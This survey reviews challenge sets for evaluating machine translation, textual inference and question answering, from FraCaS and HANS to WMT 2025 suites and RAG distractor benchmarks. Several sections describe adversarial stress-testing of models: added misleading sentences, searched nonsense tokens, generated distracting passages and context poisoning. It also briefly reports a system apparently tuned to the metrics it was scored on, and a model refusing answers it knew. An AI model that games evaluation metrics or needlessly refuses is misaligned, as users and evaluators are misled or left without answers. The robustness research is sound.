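| Claude 4 | 3 | 23 | 5 | 14 |
| CommandA-WMT | 6 | 6 | 9 | 34 |
| Yandex | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The ranks are not directly comparable across columns, because the judges ranked fewer than 20 systems, while the linguistic suite covered ten and the other two covered about 40. Differences in rank can also reflect small differences in quality. But a system's place in the general ranking is a poor guide to its place on a given suite.

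*Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes the linguistic suite, which has 465 items covering 55 phenomena in 13 categories. Patterns written in advance automatically match many right and wrong translations, and linguists judged the rest, initially about 45% of the outputs. The ten systems tested were already among the best in the competition, and the weakest passed 83.2% of the items. The systems averaged 97.0% on words with several meanings and 80.4% on idioms and other fixed expressions, the hardest category.

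Verb semantics produced the largest gap, with one system at 100% and another at 42.9%. The reported percentages are all multiples of one seventh, so the category may contain as few as seven sentences, in which case the gap comes from only four of them.

Manakhimova and colleagues had also tightened their standard to match what a university expects from trainee translators, and they rejected translations that followed the English structure too closely even if the grammar was correct. For "the course objectives are given to them right up front", weaker systems put the Russian word for "them" at the end, where Russian normally places the most important information. A reader would still understand the sentence, so such failures matter much more to someone who needs a publishable translation than to someone who wants the gist of an email.

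The same researchers also found progress in some details. Some models translated faulty source sentences as the writer had probably meant them. Where the English did not reveal the speaker's gender, 33 of the 42 systems sometimes wrote forms such as "купил(а)", which covers both the masculine and the feminine of "bought".

Kocmi and colleagues report that most systems nevertheless favoured the masculine when a whole text depended on the choice, and none favoured the feminine. The gender suite consists of 1,000 Amazon reviews, divided evenly among ten types of product, for translation into Russian and Serbian. A system scores 100 if it makes every reviewer a man and −100 if it makes every reviewer a woman. Seven systems for each language scored between −10 and 10, the suite's range for balanced systems. But even these were biased for particular types of product, and the differences cancelled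 out in the total. An average over a specialised suite can therefore hide a flaw, just as an average over general text can.

Two suites of English–Icelandic terminology come close to what King and Falkedal had in mind. One tests terms from the regulations of the European Economic Area. GPT-4.1, which human judges had ranked joint second, came tenth on this suite, and an online service that the judges had not evaluated came first. That service was ninth on sports terms and 31st on Reddit posts. A translation office that works on European regulations would learn more from this suite than from the general ranking, but it would need the error rates as well as the ranks to know how much the choice of system matters. The other suite has 300 passages about five sports, most of them authentic. According to *Up to Par?* (2025), all 34 systems had at least some difficulty with them.

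Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists eight test suites in the 2026 conference programme. Their subjects include Korean computer games, legal terms in different varieties of German, and models that refuse to translate or add text of their own. Older systems could not refuse a request, so test suites have to change along with the systems they test.

WMT now also allows people to write and evaluate suites with the help of language models, provided that they explain how. *M-GATE* (2026) shows how this can work outside the competition. Two models drafted sentences for particular phenomena, and experts reviewed and rewrote them until they had 100, which are used to test translation into 29 languages. Using the same sentences for every language makes the scores comparable. But mismatches depend on the language pair, so a sentence that is hard to translate into French may be easy to translate into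 another language.

### Testing the metrics

Developers rely on metrics because people can't read every translation, and challenge sets can test these metrics too. ACES, which Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou published in 2022, contains 36,476 items covering 68 kinds of error and 146 language pairs. Each item has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and one with an error, such as a changed number or a wrong pronoun. A metric passes if it gives the good translation the higher score. The contrastive format has no drawback here, because metrics are meant to score existing translations. No metric was best on every kind of error, and the researchers advised developers to design metrics that rely more on the source and less on overlap with the reference.

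Automatic metrics can rank systems wrongly. At WMT in 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair. For English to Icelandic, however, human judges gave it 63.2 points, compared with 77.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.5 for the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its developers had used similar metrics as a training signal. An automatic metric also ranked it first on the Reddit posts for Icelandic, Russian and Serbian, so its first place in the table above may be weak evidence of how well it handles slang.

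Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, found a similar problem with language models that grade translations. Their benchmark contains 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages. Contributors had to find inputs on which all but two of up to ten systems failed, supply a correct translation, and write rules describing the expected errors. One example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word "sestry", which implies that the nurses are women.

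A language model uses these rules to check whether each translation avoids the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 37% to 44% of the evaluation examples, depending on which model did the checking, and Google Translate passed on less than 4%. The scores are low largely because of how the contributors chose the examples, and Zouhar and colleagues state that the benchmark is not meant to estimate a typical user's experience. But most of the 29 models tested were not used to select the examples, and they failed on most of them too, so the difficulties are not limited to the systems that the contributors saw.

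Without the rules, the grading models detected much less, and all six gave Gemini's translations a higher average score than the human ones. Bilingual annotators who graded a sample without the rules scored the human translations higher, at 81.4 to Gemini's 77.0. After they read the rules, the gap widened to 90.8 against 68.1, which suggests that even fluent readers overlook some of these errors or consider them minor until someone points them out.

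When the researchers also showed models the rules before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Part of the increase is trivial because some rules nearly state the answer, for example that "babka" means a pastry in the sentence. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate reached only 13.0%. For the most part, they could produce the right translation but did not recognise what made the sentence difficult.

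## What have challenge sets shown about inference between sentences?

Few people need a computer to judge whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, but researchers study the task because other tasks depend on it. For example, a question-answering system can answer "What does Peugeot manufacture?" from a report about a visit to Peugeot's car factory only if it can infer that Peugeot makes cars. Test sets for inference come from two traditions, one in linguistics and one in applications.

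The linguists' set came from FraCaS, a European project on computational semantics. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues argued in *Using the Framework* (1996) that inference tasks are the best way to test how well a system handles meaning. They wrote problems for one phenomenon at a time, including quantifiers such as "some" and "no", plurals, pronouns, comparatives and tenses. A machine-readable version, *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, contains 346 problems. In one, the premise is that some delegates finished the survey on time, and the question is whether some delegates finished the survey. The answer is yes. In another, the premise is that no delegate finished the report on time, and the question is whether no delegate finished the report. The answer is "don't know", because some may have finished it late.

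Cooper and colleagues included invalid inferences, much as parser builders included ungrammatical sentences, because a suite without them would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating". They claimed little for a system that passed, since it is much harder to draw the same inferences from a long text in which most sentences are irrelevant. They also knew of no commercial application with a substantial semantic component, so they could not take examples from a product in use.

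The Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges were based on applications. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini describe the first one in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) of PASCAL, a European research network. Annotators collected pairs of passages and hypotheses in seven settings, including web search, question answering and translation. For question answering, they took a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?", chose a passage that an existing system had returned, and turned the question and its proposed answer into a hypothesis. For example, the passage "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague" entails the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". The test had 800 pairs, half of them entailments, and nearly all the systems scored between 50% and 60%. A program that only measured word overlap scored 56.8%.

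These pairs were still not a sample of what the applications process. The annotators favoured non-trivial pairs, kept the share of entailments at half and discarded about a third of the pairs, mostly because two people disagreed about the label. The organisers warned that the scores did not directly predict performance in any application, and wanted future sets to have more "natural" distributions. To be more realistic, *The second PASCAL recognising textual entailment challenge* (Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues) took most of its pairs from the output of actual systems, and *The third PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and Dagan, 2006) added longer texts.

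In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to make simple tricks fail. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for only one sentence of each pair, so it scores 50%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no system did much better than chance in a 2016 competition, but that one scored 90.1% in late 2019. The paper concludes that success on the schemas turned out to be a poor measure of common sense. The pairing defeats any trick that ignores the changed word, but a model trained on enough text can find the answer in other ways.

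### Guessing without the premise

Neural networks needed far more examples than linguists could write. For SNLI (2015), researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that it entailed, one that it contradicted and one that was neutral. This produced 570,000 pairs. MultiNLI added 433,000 from a wider range of genres, collected in much the same way.

The crowdworkers wrote hypotheses in ways that often revealed the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs and about 53% of those in MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

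To find the giveaways, they calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))].

This is positive if the two occur together more often than by chance. "Nobody" and "no" indicated contradiction, as did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" indicated entailment. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of an entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors".

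Gururangan and colleagues then separated the pairs that their classifier had guessed correctly from the rest. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the guessable pairs in SNLI and 72.7% on the others, some of which may be hard for other reasons. Because 72.7% is still far better than chance, the model had learned more than giveaways. But its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it compared the two sentences. The problem was widespread. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), a model that saw only hypotheses did clearly better on six of ten data sets than always choosing the most common label.

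Developers can't fix this by deleting the easy pairs. If they remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Having language models write the sentences instead of crowdworkers doesn't help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in the models' sentences. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models seem to share patterns of their own. Researchers have kept trying to reduce the effect in SNLI, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) listed "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction.

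### One-word substitutions

A random sample of SNLI contains the same giveaways as the training data, so researchers began constructing test pairs in other ways. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI and replaced one word or short phrase in each. Changing "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar" produced a contradiction, while changing "A little girl is very sad" to "A little girl is very unhappy" produced an entailment. All the new words occurred in the training data, so no system could fail because it had never seen a word. Crowdworkers checked the labels of the final 8,193 pairs. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

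Three neural models scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on SNLI but between 51.9% and 65.6% on the new pairs. They did well on colours, which are common in captions, and badly on planets and on ordinals such as "fifth". One of them, ESIM, recognised 98.5% of contradictions when the two words had appeared in at least 100 contradictory training pairs, but only 40.2% when they never had. It had largely learned, one pair at a time, which words exclude each other. A model with access to WordNet, a database of relations between words, scored 83.5%, and a simple lookup in WordNet scored 85.8%.

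These totals are easy to misread because contradictions make up 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system in the experiment. Glockner and colleagues say this imbalance makes the set unsuitable as a main evaluation.

Many of the labels also depend on SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event, so "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi". In the older RTE sets, the pair would be neutral, since a president can visit both. A system can therefore be marked wrong for answering "neutral" even if it correctly distinguishes Alabama from Mississippi.

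### Competence, distraction and noise

Naik and colleagues based their stress tests on the errors of one model, the best of its type on MultiNLI. They sorted a sample of these by likely cause and wrote programs to generate many new pairs for six of the causes. Their competence tests require reasoning about antonyms, as in the Cinderella pair, or about numbers, as in the pair about Tim's cement. The distraction tests add a statement that is always true. If a premise entails "The country's history has been turbulent", it also entails "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true", so the label stays the same. The noise test puts one typing error into the hypothesis.

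Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran the same tests on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. These three models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They had learned from large amounts of text before learning the inference task from MultiNLI. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The 2017 model is the one whose errors inspired the tests.

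| Test | Example of the change | 2017 model | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | none | 74.2 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Antonyms | "love" becomes "hate" | 15.1 | 64.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| Numbers | "350 pounds" becomes "less than 750 pounds" | 21.2 | 56.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 47.2 | 61.2 | 71.0 | 64.3 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 39.5 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
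| Length | "and true is true" five times after the premise | 48.2 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Spelling | "athlete" becomes "athleet" | 51.1 | 79.5 | 83.5 | 85.3 |

Of the six systems that Naik and colleagues tested, the 2017 model did best on ordinary pairs but worst on four of the six stress tests. This is unsurprising because the tests were modelled on its errors. The transformers did much better, though negation still lowered each one's score by more than 28 points.

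Models don't always fail a test for the reason its name suggests. Naik and colleagues expected "not" to make models answer "contradiction", but the models more often answered "neutral", probably because the extra words made the two sentences less alike. In the number test, 78.3% of the errors that two of the models shared were false entailments, which the researchers attribute to the many words the sentences have in common.

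Adding a single "and true is true" to the hypothesis lowered XLNet's accuracy by almost 20 points, but adding more repetitions raised accuracy nearly to the original level. If the phrase were simply a distraction, repeating it should do more harm. The results therefore don't identify a fault that would also affect ordinary text.

The spelling test is closer to real use. A program chose its errors, but one error in a ten-word sentence is about the rate at which people made mistakes when they retyped questions for Ravichander and colleagues. The transformers lost between 4.7 and 6.5 points on this test.

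Aspillaga and colleagues warn that some of their noise is far more aggressive than users should expect in practice, mainly in their question-answering tests, where they altered every word of the passage. When they replaced a letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard, RoBERTa's share of exactly correct answers fell from 85.8% to 30.4%. They present such results as an upper limit on the harm that noise can do.

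They also removed the premises from MultiNLI and found that the transformers did no better than choosing the most common label. They took this as evidence that the models don't exploit giveaways in the hypothesis. That conclusion is too strong, because a model trained only on sentence pairs may default to one label when the premise is missing but could still be influenced by giveaways when it is present.

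### Word-overlap traps

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested their suspicion that models answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. Their challenge set, HANS, covers three versions of this shortcut.

| The model assumes that a premise entails | Where this works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
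| any unbroken string of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| any complete grammatical unit within it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

For each version of the shortcut, the researchers wrote five templates where it works and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right where the shortcut works. Most scores were below 10% where it fails, although random guessing would give 50%. BERT got 49% right when the hypothesis repeated a clause that followed "if" or a similar word, but 0% when the subject and object were swapped.

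The pattern is more informative than a low overall score would be, because the researchers had predicted it. If the pairs were merely difficult, one would expect errors on both labels. Crowdworkers found HANS fairly difficult, but their accuracy was similar on both labels, at 75% for entailments and 77% for the other pairs. Three linguists averaged 97%.

Training on MultiNLI did little to move the models beyond the shortcut. Of its 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 support the broadest version of the shortcut and only 261 contradict it. Exceptions this rare also have almost no effect on a model's score on a randomly sampled test set. Adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data removed most of the failures, so the networks were capable of learning the task.

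### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments were trained on SNLI or MultiNLI, where they learned both the task and the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. A general language model of 2025 or 2026 can do inference from an instruction, without such training, and can easily explain why "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors." The scores from 2018 to 2020 are therefore not evidence about its weaknesses.

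A high score on the old sets would not prove much either, since models may have seen the items in training, as with the old parsing sentences. Some labels are also doubtful. Naik and colleagues had three annotators check 100 antonym pairs, and at least two accepted the label for only 86, so a model that interprets every pair correctly could lose many points. Adversarial NLI is harder, but people wrote its items to defeat particular models, so its scores don't estimate how well a model would perform in actual use.

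### Inference inside an application

Developers can compare a translation test with the texts that people translate, but inference has no deployment distribution of its own to compare a test with. As Kocijan and colleagues observe, people don't ordinarily label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. SNLI's test set resembles its training set, but both reflect what crowdworkers write when asked for three sentences about a caption. The proportions in FraCaS follow the interests of linguists, and the organisers of the first RTE challenge chose an even split. None of these distributions is more realistic than the others until someone specifies what the inference is for.

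One solution is to test inference inside a larger task that does have users. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, did this with news summaries. To avoid repeating itself, a summariser has to recognise when several sentences contain the same information. The organisers collected statements, most of them from automatic summaries, and used a search engine to retrieve up to 100 sentences for each. Systems then had to find the sentences that entailed the statement. Only 1,308 of the 22,426 candidates (5.8%) did.

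With so few entailing sentences, a system can label most candidates correctly and still be wrong about most of those it accepts. Suppose a system correctly labels 90% of the entailing sentences and 90% of the others. In a balanced set, 90% of the sentences it accepted would be entailing. In this set, only 5.8 of every 100 candidates are entailing, so it would accept 0.9 × 5.8 = 5.2 entailing sentences and 0.1 × 94.2 = 9.4 others, and only 36% of those it accepted would be entailing. The best system in the challenge achieved an F-score of 48.0, compared with 37.4 for accepting the search engine's first five results.

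The retrieved sentences also make HANS look more relevant. A search engine picks sentences that share words with the statement, but about 19 in 20 of these did not entail it. The overlap was usually less complete than in HANS, and the sentences were less stilted, but a model that relied on shared words would still accept far too many of them. Pairs that overlap without entailment are rare in MultiNLI but may be normal in an application that begins with a search.

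How good inference needs to be also depends on what it is used for. In a second task, systems had to decide whether a statement was new to someone who had read the earlier articles. The best run scored 90.95, compared with 78.47 for calling every statement new. It found only about a fifth of the earlier sentences that entailed the old statements, but one such sentence was enough to show that a statement wasn't new.

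A third task came close to checking claims against a source. Other programs had extracted claims, such as one about Simon Cowell's age, and cited a document for each. Inference systems had to decide whether the document supported the claim. The best F-score was 19.02, only somewhat better than the 12.07 for accepting every claim. Only two teams took part, and their systems had to process whole documents, so the result is weak evidence of what was possible at the time. An advantage of the task was that the claims and their errors came from working systems.

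People who check claims also have a reason to decide how strictly a claim must follow from a text. The first RTE challenge accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. For example, it counted a text about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal as entailing that he died in 1993, although he could have died of his wounds the next year. That standard would suit most newspaper readers, but a lawyer checking a date might want explicit confirmation.

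The disadvantage is that a wrong verdict can have several causes. The system may have misjudged the inference, or it may have failed to identify "the Texan" in one article as Lance Armstrong. In the summary task, the search engine also missed about 20% of the entailing sentences, so the inference systems never received them. A score for the whole application doesn't separate these causes, but sets like FraCaS and HANS can help isolate failures of inference.

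A realistic set also becomes outdated when the systems that produce the claims change. The errors of fact-extraction programs from 2011 would be a poor test for a program that checks a present-day chatbot's answers. The checking program's developers would need a sample of the chatbot's actual claims, with the pages it cites and the natural proportion of unsupported claims. They would also need to ask the people who rely on those answers how much support they expect from a citation.

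## What have challenge sets shown about question answering?

Testers can compare the questions in a question-answering test with the questions people really ask, which they can't do for labelled pairs of sentences. How closely the test questions match real ones depends largely on who wrote them and what the writers could see while writing.

### Where the questions come from

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began testing question answering in 1999, as part of its TREC evaluations of search technology. Systems received a question and had to find the answer in a large collection of news articles. People involved in the evaluation wrote most of the first year's questions, often by turning a statement in an article into a question. These questions repeated the article's words, which made the article easier to find. So for the 2000 round, the organisers drew on logs of what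 people had typed into Excite, a search engine, and Encarta, Microsoft's encyclopedia. Until 2001, they used only questions whose answers were in the collection.

SQuAD's questions also came from crowdworkers who were looking at the text, so they already knew the answer and the paragraph was certain to contain it. A SQuAD score therefore measures how well a system finds an answer in a passage that someone else has already found. Suppose a product's search component retrieves a suitable passage for 70% of users' questions, and its reading component answers 85% of those correctly. If it can't answer without the passage, the product answers about 60% of all questions correctly (0.70 × 0.85).

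Users also phrase questions differently, because they haven't read the passage and so can't reuse its wording. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2020), in *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*, note that models had matched human accuracy on questions from the same source as their training data. The models were less reliable on paraphrased questions and on questions that shared few words with the passage.

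Natural Questions, which Google researchers released in 2019, consists of queries that people typed into Google. Annotators received each query with a Wikipedia page from the search results and marked the paragraph and the short answer, if there was one. They found no suitable paragraph for about half the queries, so a system also has to recognise when a page doesn't contain the answer. Its score reflects how well it handles questions from people who wanted to know something. These queries are not a random sample of searches either, because the researchers kept fairly long queries that looked like questions and had a Wikipedia page among the top results. Like SQuAD, the set lacks the speech recognition errors in NoiseQA.

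### The Jeff Dean sentence

When Jia and Liang tested reading systems in 2017, the best one scored 84.7 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 91.2 for people. In one SQuAD passage, Peyton Manning is the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, at 39, and the previous record-holder, John Elway, won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. Asked "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", a system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, and BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

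Their main method, AddSent, produces such sentences in four steps. First, a program alters the question so that the new sentence can't answer the original. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here 38 became 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV. Next, the program takes a false answer of the right type from a fixed list, where the answer for a person is Jeff Dean. It then uses about 50 hand-written rules to combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement. Finally, five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer.

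Each system is scored only on the approved version that produces its worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, adds one approved sentence at random, without testing it on the system first. In two other variants, a program searches for ten words that lower the system's score the most, whether or not they are grammatical together. AddAny can use common words and words from the question, while AddCommon uses only common words. The table gives average F1 scores for people and for the four systems that Jia and Liang used while developing these methods.

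| Added text | How the text is chosen | Four systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | one approved sentence at random | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | the worst of up to five approved sentences | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | a search over common words | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny | a search over common words and question words | 6.7 | not tested |

They also ran AddSent and AddOneSent on 12 other published systems. The average score for all 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 46.6 when the added sentence was chosen at random, and to 36.4 when it was the most harmful one. About a quarter of the larger fall therefore comes from trying several sentences and counting only the most harmful.

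The human score for AddSent also needs careful interpretation, because it counts the worst of five attempts and people make occasional slips. If a group of annotators gives a wrong answer 4% of the time by chance, the probability of at least one error in five attempts is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison, and people lost only 3.4 points on it. Only 27.3% of people's wrong answers on AddSent came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four systems. Jia and Liang checked 100 of one system's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question.

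The systems' ranking also changed. In Potts's comparison, the system ranked seventh on ordinary SQuAD came first on AddSent, and the third-ranked system fell to twelfth. A buyer who expected misleading text would have had reason to choose a system other than the top one on SQuAD.

The failures suggest that the systems relied on matching words. Of the questions that the stronger version of BiDAF still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. When a question closely copies the passage, a system can find the right sentence by matching words, so SQuAD's method of collecting questions probably protected these systems from some of the errors they would have made with real users.

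The nonsense words are weaker evidence of a general fault than the grammatical sentences, because they lower the scores of other systems less. AddAny sequences chosen to defeat the stronger BiDAF reduced its score to 2.7, but two systems of a different design still scored 48.8 and 51.1 on them. On grammatical sentences chosen the same way, those two systems scored 32.7 and 34.2, and BiDAF scored 34.2.

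Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences. Its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when they changed the list of false answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid answering with names like Jeff Dean. Later systems scored higher, but not necessarily because they were better at ignoring added sentences. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) attributes its BERT-based system's high AddSent score largely to better accuracy on ordinary questions.

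People looking for a quarterback's name don't add a sentence about Champ Bowl XXXIV to the passage, so the score of 36.4 doesn't estimate accuracy in use. But a page about the Super Bowl lists many quarterbacks, ages and games, and most of those facts almost answer the question. A system that can't distinguish them from the answer would fail on such a page even if nobody had altered it.

### Near misses in retrieved text

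Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search for relevant passages and give them to a language model along with the question. The search engine looks for text that resembles the question, so it tends to return the kind of passage that Jia and Liang had to construct.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading such passages are. They gave a model a question q and a passage p that didn't contain the answer, and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage was no help. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

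DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a second program to improve the ranking made the top irrelevant passages even more distracting. This is a problem for developers, because a better search component finds more of the right passages, but the wrong ones it returns are also more convincing.

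The researchers also had a language model write distracting passages. One discusses the misconception that Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, was given this passage after one that named the correct film, *Honeysuckle Rose*, but still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

They then tested seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on Natural Questions. With only the right passage, the models answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of the questions correctly. Adding a strongly distracting passage, retrieved or generated, lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, while a weakly distracting one lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4. The largest model still lost 5.9 points with a strongly distracting passage, so size reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

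These losses are much smaller than those in 2017, and they occur only when a strongly distracting passage is present. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found at least one highly distracting passage among the first ten results for more than 60% of queries. Such passages are therefore common in practice, although the loss with ten passages may differ from the loss with two.

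Training on distracting passages worked better than it had for BiDAF, perhaps because the passages were more varied. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 items from Natural Questions, many with strongly distracting passages. Its accuracy on a different question set, WebQA, rose from 40.6% to 51.0%. Training on ordinary search results raised it to 48.0–48.6%, so most of the gain came from practice with retrieved text of any kind.

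### Larger models and harder distractors

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, takes questions from 11 existing tests and adds an unrelated document, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative", which is misleading text a language model wrote for that question. The table shows results for four of the seven models. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several passages, and AIME25 is a mathematics competition.

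| Model | MuSiQue, no added text | Unrelated document | Hard negative | AIME25, no added text | Unrelated document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

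Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost 50 points on MuSiQue, but only 1.6 on another retrieval test, SealQA. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a difference of three or four points there may come from a single problem.

The drop of up to 80% that Lee and colleagues report is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. The figure is so large partly because they combined the model's 11 scores using a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to very low scores. One score, for handling retail customers' requests, fell from 10.2 to 0.8 and dominates the result. The ordinary average of the same scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean fell by 38.3%.

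The distractors are also harder to interpret than Jia and Liang's. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped to solve the problem, but the remaining ones may still mislead a careful person. If one passage gives 1912 as the year of an event and another gives 1921, a model can't tell from the text alone which is right. Some of the lost points may be due to such conflicts rather than poor reading.

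Real archives and websites contain conflicting dates, so a system needs a way to handle them. Depending on the product, the right response could be to prefer the more reliable source, report both dates or decline to answer. If only one answer is scored as correct, a sensible refusal counts the same as a mistake.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) illustrates the problem with refusals. The experimenters told a model to answer only from the passages provided. When these were true but off-topic, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer many of the questions without them. For example, it correctly named the team Kaepernick played for when given no passages, but replied "Not enough information" when given the retrieved ones. Overall, it was about six points more accurate with no passages than with unaltered retrieved ones. Amiraz and colleagues' measure treats declining as the ideal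 response to an irrelevant passage, but here it counts as a failure. A law firm that wants every answer backed by its own documents would prefer the refusals, while someone asking about a footballer would prefer an answer.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) contains the closest recent equivalent of the Jeff Dean sentence. It surrounds the right record with records of similarly named characters from fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 performed well despite the similar names. But 35.4% of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, and the experiment didn't include records about the same character with a different date, which may be a harder test.

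### Text with no bearing on the question

Researchers have also tested whether irrelevant text harms models when it doesn't resemble an answer. In its summary of earlier studies, *MUDDLE* (2026) reports that the harm depends on how the text relates to the question and that some off-topic documents help.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put invented words totaling about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before questions from four difficult tests. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any test, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1.

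Accuracy on individual questions changed much more than the average did. If a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% on one question and falls from 90% to 50% on another, the average change is zero, but the average size of the change is 40 points. On the tenth of questions where each model's accuracy fell most in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26.2 points and GPT-5.5 lost 10.0. The worst tenth would show a loss even if the extra text had no effect, because accuracy varies from one set of runs to another. The researchers estimated this effect from the runs without extra text and subtracted it.

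These results come from models answering with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Letting GPT-5.4 reason even briefly greatly reduced the changes, though it still did worse on some questions. Lee and colleagues found instead that, with distractors present, accuracy was lower when models reasoned longer. The two findings may be compatible, since long reasoning about misleading text can lead a model to a wrong answer, while invented words give it nothing to reason about.

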